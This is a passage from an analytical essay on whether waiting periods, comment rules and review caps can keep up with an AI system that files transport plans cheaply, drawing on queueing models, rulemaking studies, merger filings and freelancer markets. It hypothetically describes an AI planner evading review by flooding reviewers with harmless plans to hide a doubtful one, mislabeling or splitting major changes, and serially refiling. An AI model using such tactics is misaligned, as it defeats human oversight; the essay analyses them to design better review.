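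The only gain is a one-off 60-day gap in which no plans come due. The reviewers can use those 1,440 hours for 480 full reviews of plans that would otherwise have taken effect.

A longer wait would give reviewers more time per plan if it made the planner file less. It would do so under a pending cap, which limits how many plans one planner may have awaiting review. By Little's law, if the AI system may have only 480 plans pending and each stays pending for 60 days, it can file an average of eight a day. Doubling the wait cuts this to four, and the reviewers can spend six hours on each. Without a cap, a longer wait affects the filing rate only through the small rise in the submission threshold that comes from discounting.

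### Queues close to capacity

The committee could instead insist on a full review of every plan, however long the planner has to wait for it. This turns the pending plans into a queue. In the simplest model of a queue, plans arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, the reviewers complete an average of μ a day when they have work, and the length of a review varies at random. The average time from filing to decision is then

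1/(μ − λ) days.

Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula, in which the time spent waiting for a review to begin is the product of three factors: one for congestion, one for how much review times vary, and the average length of a review. The simple formula follows from theirs if review times have a particular distribution, the exponential, and the review itself is added to the wait. With μ = 8, it gives these results:

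| Plans filed per day (λ) | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision | Average number pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5% | One-third of a day | 1.7 |
| 7.5 | 93.75% | 2 days | 15 |
| 7.9 | 98.75% | 10 days | 79 |
| 8 or more | 100% or more | No steady state | Keeps growing |

The model's average time to a decision is one-third of a six-hour day, or two hours, which is less than the three hours a review is supposed to take. The average is this low because the model treats the four reviewers as a single server, as though they all worked on the same plan and finished it in 45 minutes. If they work separately, the average is about 0.6 days at five plans a day and 10.2 days at 7.9. The simplification matters little near capacity, where a plan spends nearly all its time waiting for review.

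Queues form even when the average load is below capacity, because plans arrive unevenly. When few arrive, reviewers run out of work, and they cannot save the idle hours for a busy week. The closer the average load is to capacity, the less spare time reviewers have to clear the plans that accumulate in busy periods.

Repeat reviews use up that spare time quickly. Bartolucci and Vivo model errors that escape a first check and return later as extra work for the same team. Suppose the committee receives 7.5 plans a day, and one review in 20 ends with the plan going back into the queue. The load rises to about 7.9 reviews a day, and the average time to a final decision rises from two days to ten. Bartolucci and Vivo also find that it is rational for a congested team to check less, since every hour spent on one draft delays all the others. The team lets more low- and medium-risk drafts through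 unread and spends less time on the risky ones.

When plans arrive faster than the committee can review them, the wait has no long-run average because the backlog keeps growing. The backlog equation in *AI Space Physics* (2026) gives tomorrow's backlog as today's backlog plus new arrivals minus the number reviewed, or zero if that is negative. With 400 arrivals and eight reviews a day, the committee's backlog grows by 392 plans a day. After 60 days it is 23,520 plans, and a plan joining the end of the queue then would wait about eight years. *AI Space Physics* requires average arrivals to be no greater than review capacity. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a queue with random arrivals has no steady state when the two are equal.

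### More reviewers, better tools or fewer submissions

Hiring more reviewers is the obvious response, but Naito explains why it may help only temporarily. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while reviewing time grows by a fixed number of hours, the load eventually overtakes it, however much spare capacity there was at the start. At 30 per cent growth, doubling the number of reviewers postpones this by 2.6 years if no further hiring follows. Permanently cutting the load by 95 per cent postpones it by 11.4 years. Steady percentage growth is a plausible assumption while more people are starting to use AI to write submissions. It is less convincing for a single bus planner, whose output might jump to 400 plans a day and then level off or fall as it runs out of changes worth proposing.

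AI can also help the reviewers. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers with a fixed amount of attention who can check a scientific paper, trust it unread or ignore it. As writing takes less effort, the number of papers grows but the number that readers can check does not, so the share they check falls towards zero. They come to trust authors with good reputations and ignore everyone else. This reverses if the attention needed to check a paper falls proportionally faster than the effort needed to write one. To review 400 plans a day with no loss of depth, the committee would need tools that cut the reviewers' time per plan from three hours to 3.6 minutes.

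A tool can achieve that only if the reviewers rely on its judgement, and it may make the same mistakes as the planner. Kuhle cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. In Kuhle's model, an AI referee that favors papers agreeing with its own answer filters out the work that could have corrected it. A bus planner that overestimates how far elderly passengers will walk could get its plans past a checker that makes the same mistake.

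Another possibility is to make the supply of reviewers grow with the number of submissions. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes a scheme for scientific journals in which each submission must name a peer who will do some reviewing in return. Peers first rank short summaries, ten at a time, and only the best papers get full reviews. Ranking ten summaries takes about an hour. The committee could not do even this on its own, since ranking each day's 400 summaries once would take 40 hours. If each plan had to come with a person willing to review for an hour or two, the number of such people would limit the AI system's output.

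Naito's own remedy limits the load without asking anyone to judge whether a submission is any good. It has three parts:

- **A score** estimates the work each submission will cause from things a clerk or a program can count, such as pages, claims and references, compared with the median for the field.
- **A cap** limits the total time reviewers spend, for example to 100 hours a week, and unfinished work carries over to the next week.
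- **A slower route** admits submissions that are unusually heavy or that exceed the submitter's allowance, at a cost that the submitter pays separately for each one.

The score is included because limiting only the number of plans encourages denser submissions. An AI system allowed eight plans a day could put 50 route changes in each.

To show that the slower route is feasible, Naito describes an office where a person with verified identity must wait, perhaps for two hours, before each submission can go forward. Unlike a 60-day waiting period, which thousands of plans can sit through at once without occupying anybody, this wait takes up people's time. At two hours each, 392 plans a day would require 784 hours, or about 130 people waiting six hours each. Naito doesn't recommend the office as it stands, because it would be hard on disabled people and on anyone who lives far away.

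The cap keeps reviews thorough but does not guarantee a prompt decision. If demand keeps growing, the share of submissions that get reviewed has to shrink, or the queue will grow without limit. Naito simulated the whole design under assumed growth rates and found that it postponed overload by a median of three years compared with expanding review alone. If submitters learn to defeat the score within about six years, the design does better than expanding review alone in fewer than half of the simulated cases. Limits on the number of submissions are more robust than the score because they slow the growth of the load.

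### When the time runs out

If reviewers cannot read every plan, what happens to the unread ones when the wait expires depends on the default. Suppose the committee reads eight of each day's 400 plans in full and never gets to the other 392. If plans take effect unless the committee objects, as major rules do under the Congressional Review Act unless Congress disapproves, all 392 take effect. If one plan in 20 is flawed, that means about 372 good plans and 20 bad ones. If plans need explicit approval, none of the 392 takes effect.

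Kuhle's model of readers can be used to choose between these outcomes. Suppose a good plan brings a benefit B, a bad one does damage D, and refusing a plan brings neither benefit nor damage. Approving an unread plan is better than refusing it only if the chance that it is good exceeds D/(B + D). If that chance is 95 per cent, approval is the better default as long as D is less than 19 times B. This probably holds for moving a bus stop but not for closing the only route to a hospital. The calculation changes if doing nothing is itself dangerous, for example when the plan repairs an unsafe junction.

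The default also affects what the planner files. If unreviewed plans take effect, a planner with one doubtful plan can file 399 harmless ones on the same day. This cuts the doubtful plan's chance of a full review from certainty to 2 per cent if reviewers choose at random. If unreviewed plans are refused, the same tactic cuts the doubtful plan's chance of taking effect to at most 2 per cent, so the planner does better to file only its strongest plans, unless it is competing with other planners and wants to crowd them out.

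Refusing plans when they expire also causes problems. A committee can kill a plan by ignoring it, without giving a reason or taking any blame. If refiling a lapsed plan costs only $2, an AI system has little reason not to do it, so the same plans may come back every 60 days. As good plans lapse in large numbers, the committee will come under pressure to sign them unread. If it gives in, plans will in practice be approved without review, under signatures that suggest somebody checked them.

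A longer wait does not change these numbers. It only delays when the 392 unread plans a day take effect, if the default is approval, or lapse, if the default is refusal. Leaving plans pending until somebody decides amounts to refusing most of them, because a decision that takes eight years is of little use to a bus network.

### Where a longer wait still helps

The argument against longer waits applies when the load stays above capacity, but a wait can deal with a short burst. Suppose the AI system normally files five plans a day but files an extra 400 on one day, after a change in the law. At eight reviews a day, reviewers reach the last of these after about 50 days. A 60-day wait therefore allows a full review of every plan, while a 30-day wait would leave roughly 160 of the burst unread. With the longer wait, the backlog takes about 133 days to clear, because reviewers can handle only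 three more plans a day than normally arrive. A second burst of the same size before then could overwhelm them.

Naito proves more generally that if the load never exceeds capacity by more than a fixed total over any run of days, the backlog never grows by more than that total. The result assumes that a burst does not itself attract more submissions. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, argue that in scientific publishing it may, because a surge of papers makes reviewing less accurate, which encourages other authors to take a chance on submitting. The effects therefore outlast the surge. They make this argument informally and leave modeling the process over time to later work.

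A longer wait also helps with rare, important plans. A proposal to close a railway line might need 600 hours of review, which would occupy all four reviewers for 25 days. Ten days would be too short for a proper review even if nothing else were pending, while 60 days would also leave time for a public hearing. But somebody has to recognise the important plan among the 24,000 pending. If the planner labels its own plans, it may label the closure as routine or divide it into 30 small timetable changes, none of which looks important.

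Some facts emerge only with time, however many reviewers there are. If a plan assumes that 300 pupils will take the bus to a new school, anybody can check by counting them once the school opens. Waiting for such facts can cope with a fast planner better than reading each plan does, because one observation may test many plans. If 3,000 pending plans rely on the same forecast of winter passenger numbers, one winter's ticket sales will show whether the forecast was sound. Somebody still has to collect the figures and be able to stop the plans if the forecast was wrong. A fixed wait may also end too early. If the school bus plan is filed in June, a 60-day wait runs out before the school opens, so the committee would do better to tie the wait to the opening.

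### How weak review invites more filing

The models so far assume that the number of plans does not depend on how well the committee reviews them. In what Ford calls the "patent spiral", it does, because cheap filing weakens examination and weaker examination attracts more filing.

In Ford's model, an applicant files if the chance of getting a patent, multiplied by the patent's value, exceeds the cost of applying. In his example, an invalid patent costs $30,000 to apply for and is worth $150,000, so applicants file only if their chance is above 20 per cent. A patent office that correctly rejected nine out of ten invalid applications would therefore deter them. If software cut the cost to $3,000, filing would be worthwhile at any chance above 2 per cent, and the same office would no longer deter them.

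In the other half of the spiral, more applications lead to worse examination. Ford argues that an office that doubles its hiring has to accept weaker candidates or pay more, and that a larger office is harder to coordinate. Each patent it grants also adds to the earlier inventions that examiners must search before granting the next, so a proper review takes longer as approvals accumulate. Something similar could happen to the transport committee. If hundreds of changes take effect every day, a reviewer must check each new plan against a network that has changed since the planner drafted it, and three hours may no longer be enough.

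Ford acknowledges that his evidence is suggestive at best. Between 2001 and 2012, the number of American patent examiners rose from 3,061 to 7,831, and applications per examiner fell from 107 a year to 69.5. He estimates that the time available for each application rose from about 19 hours to 29. A simple account of overload would predict a fall, although applications also took longer to get through the office. Ford suggests that less able examiners may have needed the extra hours, but he knows of no direct evidence that the quality of examination fell.

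Bergstrom and Gross model a similar loop in scientific publishing. Authors submit to a leading journal if the reward for publication, multiplied by their chance of acceptance, exceeds the cost of submitting. Less accurate reviewing gives weak papers a better chance, so more authors submit. The journal must then ask more of its best reviewers or turn to less accurate ones, which encourages still more submissions. Only the ratio of reward to cost matters in the model, so halving the cost of submitting has the same effect as doubling the reward.

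Their journal publishes a fixed number of papers, however many arrive, so each extra submission lowers the other authors' chances. This limits how far the loop can go. Refusal on expiry sets a similar limit for the transport committee, because at most eight plans a day can take effect if reviewers sign only plans they have read. Approval on expiry sets no such limit, because each additional plan makes a reviewer less likely to read any of the others. The planner's chance of success therefore rises with the number of plans it files.

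## The record of human agencies under comment rules and waiting periods

American agencies have worked under these procedures for decades, so their record can show whether and how the procedures slowed them down. Published notices give the dates when an agency proposed and finalized a rule, but almost no agency has recorded how many hours its staff spent on it. Researchers have therefore measured how long rulemaking takes far more often than how much staff work it requires, although AI drafting changes the staff work most.

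### The ossification thesis

Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), used the word "ossification" for slow rulemaking at a Duke Law School symposium in 1990. McGarity (1992) developed the idea in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, arguing that rulemaking had slowed because Congress and the White House had added analyses and reviews, and the courts had begun to take a "hard look" at the reasoning behind each rule. An agency that expected a lawsuit had to assemble a record that could survive one.

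In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) drew four predictions from this literature. Ossified agencies would propose fewer rules, take longer to finish them, abandon more of them and turn to less open ways of making policy.

Richard Pierce's *Seven Ways to Deossify Agency Rulemaking* (1995) put most of the blame for slow rulemaking on the courts. Pierce wrote in his treatise on administrative law that it was not unusual for one rule to take ten years and a tenth of an agency's staff. Much of the early evidence came from individual examples such as car safety. The federal car safety agency lost six of twelve court cases about its rules but only one about a recall. It largely gave up setting standards in advance and relied on recalling defective cars.

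### Forty years of Interior Department rules

Jason and Susan Yackee tested the predictions on every notice-and-comment proposal that the Department of the Interior published from 1950 to 1990. They found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules, on subjects from grazing and mining to endangered species. They chose the department partly because its four main rule-writing agencies existed throughout the period. They compared proposals made before and after the end of 1975, when ossification is supposed to have set in.

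| | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Rules final within 200 days of proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Rules final within a year of proposal | About 90% | About 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

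The time it took for nine in ten rules to become final rose from about one year to about two, but the department also issued over 50 per cent more rules a year than it had between 1955 and 1975.

The number of rules an agency issued seems to have depended more on what Congress wanted and paid for than on formal procedure. The Fish and Wildlife Service issued far more rules after the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave it new duties. The Bureau of Indian Affairs and the National Park Service issued fewer as their budgets shrank. Four agencies are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if staff time limited the number of rules and formal procedure mostly affected how long each one took.

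The word counts are this study's closest measure of the effort needed to enact a rule. A 1959 Park Service rule addressed the public's comments in one sentence, which said that the agency had considered all relevant matters. A 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, came with nearly 6,000 words on the comments and another 6,000 on the rule's history and justification. Yackee and Yackee suggest that some of the extra time may have led to better explanations. They could not count the rules that agencies never proposed because of the work involved, and a procedure that screens out rules by demanding effort would mainly affect those.

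In an earlier study of the whole federal government, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Yackee and Yackee found that agencies could still issue many rules fairly quickly, and that procedural requirements might even speed them up. Cary Coglianese, reviewing the study in Jotwell, puts the sample at 14,495 rules. Once budgets and deadlines were accounted for, rules sent to the White House for review finished sooner than others, except among the minority still unfinished after about 21 months.

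The Yackees suggest that rules sent to the White House for review move faster because agencies give them more attention. If so, the result reflects which rules an agency treats as urgent, and it doesn't show that adding a review to an ordinary rule would speed it up.

### The rules that matter most

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied to the Interior Department study in the same journal. He argued that the ossification thesis had always concerned only high-stakes rules, roughly the hundred or so a year that the White House classes as economically significant, and that advocates such as himself had described it too broadly.

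Pierce also argued that the Yackees began measuring too late in the process. Courts will reject a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow, so an agency must do most of the work before it publishes the proposal. A study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants found that the rules took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. Pierce inferred that most of the Interior Department's rules had taken six to eight years in total. That inference is weak, because a rule about hunting or grazing may need much less preparation than an emission standard for a chemical plant.

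Pierce disputed the dividing line too. He argued that the courts were already imposing heavy burdens before 1975 and that the Supreme Court lifted some of them in 1973 and 1978, which would make the earlier period a poor example of rulemaking without ossification. He conceded, though, that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of economically significant rules.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued from 1981 to 2010. The standards took between 15 months and 19 years, with an average of 93 months, 39 of them after the proposal. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) followed 16 rules at four agencies, which took an average of about four years from start to finish. Agency averages ranged from about one year at the Securities and Exchange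 Commission to seven at the Food and Drug Administration.

These figures support Pierce's view of important rules, while the Yackees' data support their own view of ordinary ones. The figures do not show that procedure caused all of the delay, since some minor rules in GAO's sample of 16 took at least as long as major ones.

### Staff hours and calendar time

GAO also asked the four agencies how much staff time each of the 16 rules had taken, and none could say. The aviation regulator tracked how employees spent their hours, but the officials in charge of its rules considered the data unreliable. One division of the SEC had tried to record hours for each rule and then settled for broader categories.

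Officials told GAO that staff set rules aside when something more urgent came up, so the years it takes to issue a rule include time when no one is working on it. OSHA standards take 93 months on average, and a team of at least five usually works on each one. If five people worked full time for those 93 months, a standard would take about 39 years of staff time. If each gave it one day a week, it would take about eight. The published record does not show which figure is closer.

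Congress or a court set deadlines for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and those nine took an average of 55 months, little more than half as long as the rest. Some of the time OSHA usually takes must therefore have been spare, or at least available for other work. But Congress exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures, so those standards may also have needed less work.

Records of spending are slightly better. EPA identified costs of $100,000 for one minor rule, $780,000 for another and more than $13 million for a group of seven drinking-water rules. The last figure covered expert panels, public meetings and travel as well as analysis. *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (Chen and Libgober, 2021) cites a textbook estimate that a single cost-benefit analysis can easily cost millions of dollars, and it counts the harm from delay separately. An AI system could make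 much of the analysis cheaper, but an agency would still have to convene the panels and hold the meetings.

The Paperwork Reduction Act has slowed research itself by requiring agencies to get White House approval before sending out most questionnaires. Officials at the FDA and the SEC told GAO that this could add a year or more, so agencies sometimes made do with information they already had. In Stephenson's model, making it harder to act can encourage an agency to learn more first. Making it harder to ask questions has the opposite effect, and faster drafting does not remove that burden.

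### Agencies that choose their own pace

Agencies choose part of the time a rule takes. In *Bending the Rules* (2019), the political scientist Rachel Potter argues that agencies use procedure to protect their plans from the politicians and judges it is meant to benefit. An agency can hurry to finish a rule while the president, Congress and the courts are sympathetic, or hold it back until they are. It can also make a proposal hard to read or give the public less time to comment. Potter found that the timing of rules across the federal government fits this account.

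Agencies can postpone even a finished rule. A Cato Institute article on delays between White House clearance and publication considers strategy as one possible explanation. Senator James Inhofe accused EPA of deliberately holding back a proposal for 66 days. Agencies can also speed up rulemaking. According to GAO, it has increased in the outgoing administration's last months every time the White House has changed parties since 1948.

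Potter's account makes the studies of duration harder to interpret. If a rule took three years, the procedure may have taken all three, or it may have taken one and the agency then waited two more for a friendlier Congress. The account also implies that delay can help a planner as well as restrain it. Holding back a finished draft takes an agency little effort, and an AI system could hold back thousands.

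### Ways round the procedure

McGarity warned that agencies were already looking for ways to make policy with less public participation. The simplest is guidance, a statement of how an agency interprets the law or intends to use its powers. Guidance does not formally bind anyone and needs no comment period, but a company that wants to avoid trouble may treat it as binding.

There is little evidence that agencies have generally turned from binding rules to guidance to avoid procedural requirements. Yackee and Yackee counted regulations that the Interior Department published without inviting comments, and found no clear increase. They also describe a study by Connor Raso of five agencies from 1996 to 2006, which found only eight significant guidance documents for every 100 binding rules. Both counts leave out less formal instruments such as press releases and letters, and Raso could include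 only documents posted on agency websites.

Agencies often use the good-cause exemption from notice and comment. In a 2012 study of public comments, GAO estimated that agencies had issued about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of other rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal, most often citing good cause. A large share of rules therefore never went through the procedure on which the ossification debate concentrates. The figures do not measure evasion, because many of these rules dealt with emergencies or routine matters, or carried out instructions from Congress that left the agency little choice.

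A direct final rule takes effect on a set date unless someone submits a serious objection, in which case the agency withdraws it and starts again with an ordinary proposal. The FDA used this method for a rule on ozone-depleting substances, one of the 16 rules in GAO's sample, and published the proposal and the final rule on the same day. The method works well for changes that nobody opposes, but it treats silence as consent, which is safe only if the people affected have had time to read the rule.

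Agencies sometimes invite comments when the law does not require them to. The law exempts rules about public property, which covers much of what the Interior Department does, but in the late 1950s the department adopted a policy of inviting comments on them. Congress was considering whether to abolish the exemption, so the department may have been protecting its freedom to choose when to invite comments.

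### Did procedure give politicians control?

The evidence that procedure takes time is stronger than the evidence that it makes agencies do what politicians want. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Steven Balla's 1998 study of Medicare fees, gives one reason to doubt the second claim, because the agency responded more to the doctors who stood to lose than to the general practitioners the reform was meant to help. The result still fits the fire-alarm theory, since comments can show an agency who is likely to make trouble.

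Neal Woods surveyed state administrators about three common rulemaking requirements: cost-benefit analysis, risk assessment and economic impact analysis. Administrators thought that elected politicians had less influence over the content of rules where these requirements applied, especially if a rule had to pass a cost-benefit test. An agency with a long technical analysis may find it easier to tell a governor that the evidence leaves no choice. The survey measured perceptions, and the correlation doesn't show that the requirements reduced politicians' influence. But the finding is consistent with the worry that an AI planner that writes the analysis also controls what everyone else knows.

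Analysis may also change the mind of the person who does it. Chen and Libgober asked a representative sample of Americans to judge policies, and had some of them first give reasons or attempt a simple cost-benefit analysis. Attempting the analysis reduced people's tendency to support a policy because their own party had proposed it, while giving reasons made almost no difference. The attempt seemed to help whether or not people did the analysis correctly. The participants were ordinary citizens, and real regulatory analysis is far more elaborate, but if officials respond the same way, those who receive a finished analysis from an AI system would miss this benefit, however good the analysis was.

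### Sixty days before Congress

Researchers can ask a narrower question about waiting periods, because the law sets how long reviewers have. The Congressional Review Act imposes a 60-day wait on major rules, during which Congress can consider a resolution to cancel the rule. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority in each chamber can pass it, but the president can veto it.

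According to GAO, agencies issued more than 7,000 rules, 139 of them major, between January 2006 and May 2008. That is about eight a day, and Congress cancelled none of them. At that rate, agencies would have issued close to 90,000 rules since the Congressional Review Act passed in 1996. Congress had cancelled about 40 by the start of 2026, or fewer than one in 2,000.

Those cancellations all followed a change of party in the White House: one in 2001, 16 across 2017 and 2018, three in 2021 and about 20 in 2025. Nearly all the rules dated from the previous administration. A president will usually veto a resolution against his own agency's rule, so the constraint that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast described explains the pattern better than a shortage of reading time does. Congress would probably have cancelled few rules between elections even if its members had read them all.

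The waiting period itself seems to have done little. In the Act's first 20 years, Congress cancelled only one rule, an OSHA ergonomics standard meant to prevent injuries from repetitive work. OSHA issued it in November 2000, and it took effect in January 2001, two months before Congress voted. Rules issued late in one session of Congress stay open to challenge in the next, so a new majority does not need to act within the original 60 days.

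Congress has also used the Act against guidance that an agency had avoided submitting to it. The federal consumer finance regulator issued the guidance, which covered discrimination in car loans, in 2013. GAO concluded in 2017 that it counted as a rule, and Congress cancelled it in 2018, after lenders had operated under it for five years.

GAO reviews every major rule, but it mostly checks whether the agency took the required steps, such as preparing a cost-benefit analysis. The review was never meant to establish whether a rule is wise. GAO handled about five major rules a month in the period above, and this kind of check can keep up with a small number of rules.

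### Arms sales

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress before the government makes a large arms sale to another country. The sale must then usually wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is a NATO member or one of a few other close allies. Congress can block it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If Congress does nothing, the sale can go ahead.

No congressional resolution had stopped an arms sale by the end of 2025. Congress came close in 1986, when it passed a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan vetoed it after removing the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package, and the Senate upheld the veto by one vote. In 2019, Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Donald Trump vetoed them all. His administration had already declared an emergency, which allowed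 it to skip the waiting period for 22 transactions worth about $8 billion.

The more influential review takes place before the official wait begins. By custom, the administration shows a proposed sale to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees in both chambers, and any of them can ask for a hold. Administrations have usually negotiated until the hold was lifted, sometimes by changing the sale or attaching conditions. No statute requires this, and they have sometimes gone ahead despite a hold.

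If Congress does nothing during the 30-day wait, the arms sale goes through, whereas an informal hold stops it until somebody agrees to release it. The leaders of two committees can also give a large sale more attention than Congress could give each of 7,000 rules. The hold depends on the administration wanting the committees' goodwill for the next sale, a motive an AI planner would not automatically share.

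### Merger filings and the surge of 2021

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. Congress created the wait because a completed merger is hard to undo. El Paso Natural Gas bought a rival in 1957, and the government needed 17 years of litigation to separate the two companies.

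If neither agency acts within the 30 days, the companies may merge. If either agency suspects harm to competition, it can issue a "second request" for documents, which stops the merger until 30 days after the companies comply. Most filings therefore get a short review, and reviewers spend most of their time on the few that look harmful.

In fiscal year 2020, companies reported 1,637 transactions. A year later they reported 3,520, as cheap credit and the recovery from the pandemic set off a wave of deals. With the same number of reviewers, the time available for each filing would fall by more than half. The agencies could not recruit and train enough antitrust lawyers and economists within a year to make up the difference.

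The agencies had already lengthened the average wait in February 2021, when they suspended their practice of ending it early for obviously harmless deals. Ordinary deals then had to wait the full 30 days. The change saved the staff some paperwork but gave them no more time to examine the deals that worried them, since the limit for those was still 30 days.

In August 2021, the FTC announced that it could not finish investigating some deals before their waiting periods ran out. It would warn those companies by form letter that its investigation remained open and that they would merge at their own risk. The letter did not extend the wait, and it gave the FTC no new power, because the law already allowed the agency to challenge completed mergers. The threat might discourage companies with doubtful deals, but only if they believed that the FTC would find time to investigate later. In effect,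 the FTC was falling back on challenging mergers after they closed, which Congress had found inadequate in 1976.

The number of second requests rose from 48 in 2020 to 65 in 2021, then fell to 47 in 2022, when companies reported 3,152 transactions. The share of deals that received a full investigation dropped from about 3 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. Fixed review capacity would produce this pattern, but so would a surge of unusually harmless deals, and the totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

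This happened while people still did the drafting and negotiating. Filings only doubled, and each involved a real company, expensive lawyers and a fee of at least $30,000, whereas the imaginary transport committee faced an 80-fold increase in plans that cost $2 each.

Reviewers can also get more time on a particular deal. A buyer can withdraw and resubmit its filing, which gives the agency another 30 days, and companies often prefer this to a second request. Companies under full investigation commonly sign timing agreements promising not to merge before a certain date. Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews* reports that the Justice Department has introduced a new model agreement meant to focus investigations on the key issues early. Extra days for one suspicious deal can be useful because reviewers can spend them on that deal without delaying other filings.

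### A longer form

The FTC's more lasting response was to require more information from the companies. It proposed a new notification form in June 2023, adopted a shorter version in October 2024 and brought it into force in February 2025. Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form* (2026) describes the change as the most significant revision of the process in nearly four decades. Companies had to supply more documents and explain in writing where their businesses competed or supplied each other. The FTC estimated that the new form would add an average of 68 hours to the previous 37 hours of preparation, and as many as 121 hours for a buyer that competed with its target.

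At $500 an hour, the 68 hours of work cost $34,000, or about 0.03 per cent of the value of the smallest deal that normally had to be reported in 2025, which was $126 million. Hardly any company would abandon a deal over that. The form was more useful for moving work from the reviewers to the companies. If a filing explains where two companies compete, the staff do not have to spend the first weeks of the waiting period finding out.

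The FTC was trying to reduce L in Naito's inequality, the time needed to review each filing, and not V, the number of filings. It could succeed only if the new material was informative and the agency could check it faster than it could discover the same information itself. Written explanations are the part of a filing that AI can produce most easily, so the 68 hours may soon stop being much of a burden.

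The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and a federal judge in Texas struck down the new form on 12 February 2026, after a year of use. According to Baker Botts' *Fifth Circuit Denies FTC's Stay Request* (2026), the judge held that the FTC had exceeded its authority and acted arbitrarily. On 19 March, an appeals court refused to keep the new form in force while the FTC appealed. The old form returned immediately, although the FTC said it would still accept the new one. Dierking and Kocse (2026) expected the old form to remain the standard for the foreseeable future.

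Companies reported 260 transactions in November 2026, up from 227 a year earlier, when the longer form was compulsory (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260*). The increase is not evidence that the longer form had deterred anyone, because filings vary a good deal with the economy. They rose by more than that in a single month, from 202 in October to 260 in November.

The form the FTC introduced to help its reviewers had itself gone through notice-and-comment and then a hard look from a court. It took effect more than three years after the surge in filings that had overwhelmed the agencies, when filings had already fallen back to roughly 2,000 a year. The FTC may now write a replacement, but Baker Botts expects that to take a long time too.

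## Experiments and market data on cheap writing: does a written burden still filter?

Job applications provide a better test than agency records, which show how long rules took but not whether the writing involved kept bad rules out. A cover letter, like the justification for a plan, used to take effort to write, and its reader cannot directly see how good the applicant is. Online job platforms also record who applied, who got the job and how the work turned out.

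A written burden can screen applicants by the effort it requires. It can also make the letters informative, if good applicants find it easier than bad ones to write a good letter. Economists call this second effect signalling.

### What a tailored proposal was worth

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small remote jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their sample covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one engaged with the job. Text copied from an earlier proposal earned no credit for tailoring.

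| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Price cut that helped as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

The later figures start in March 2024, except for the number of applications, which starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Scores were more spread out by 2024, so a standard deviation covered more points. The value of each point fell by nearly two-thirds.

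Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring, because applicants who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A minute or two of reading and writing was enough to separate careful workers from careless ones. In 2024, the time an applicant spent still predicted good work, but the tailoring of the proposal no longer did. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

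With AI, the applications' scores varied more than before. Employers could still tell the proposals apart, but they could no longer learn much about the workers from the differences.

Applications per job doubled, as one would expect if easier drafting weakens a screen that relies on effort. The later part of the sample has 46 per cent more applicants, and each sent 23 per cent more applications, even though the platform limits how many a member may send each month. But Galdin and Silbert did not isolate the cause, and more people may have turned to freelancing for other reasons. They estimate that employers considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12, which was a smaller share of the applications they received.

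To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and then simulated it without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. The combined gain to employers and workers fell by only 1 per cent. Employers got weaker workers but paid about 5 per cent less, because abler workers tended to charge more and could no longer justify their rates. Workers' gains fell by about 4 per cent.

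These results depend on the model, which estimates workers' ability from the prices they asked and the time they spent applying. The simulation also treats proposals as worthless, although real employers still placed some value on them in 2024.

### A writing tool for some of the applicants

ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so a comparison of the years before and after its release may also reflect other changes. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses a narrower change on the same platform. In April 2023, Freelancer.com added a button that wrote a tailored cover letter, but only for members on plans that cost at least $8.95 a month. Employers could not see who had used it. The study covers 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing over eight months. It measures tailoring by how closely the important words in a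 letter match those in the job post.

Cui and colleagues compared how letters changed for members with and without the button. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using the button raised it by 1.31. Workers who had written the most generic letters gained the most, which narrowed the gap between them and the better writers. Access also seemed to raise the chance of hearing from an employer by about 5 per cent, but this result did not hold in the study's robustness checks.

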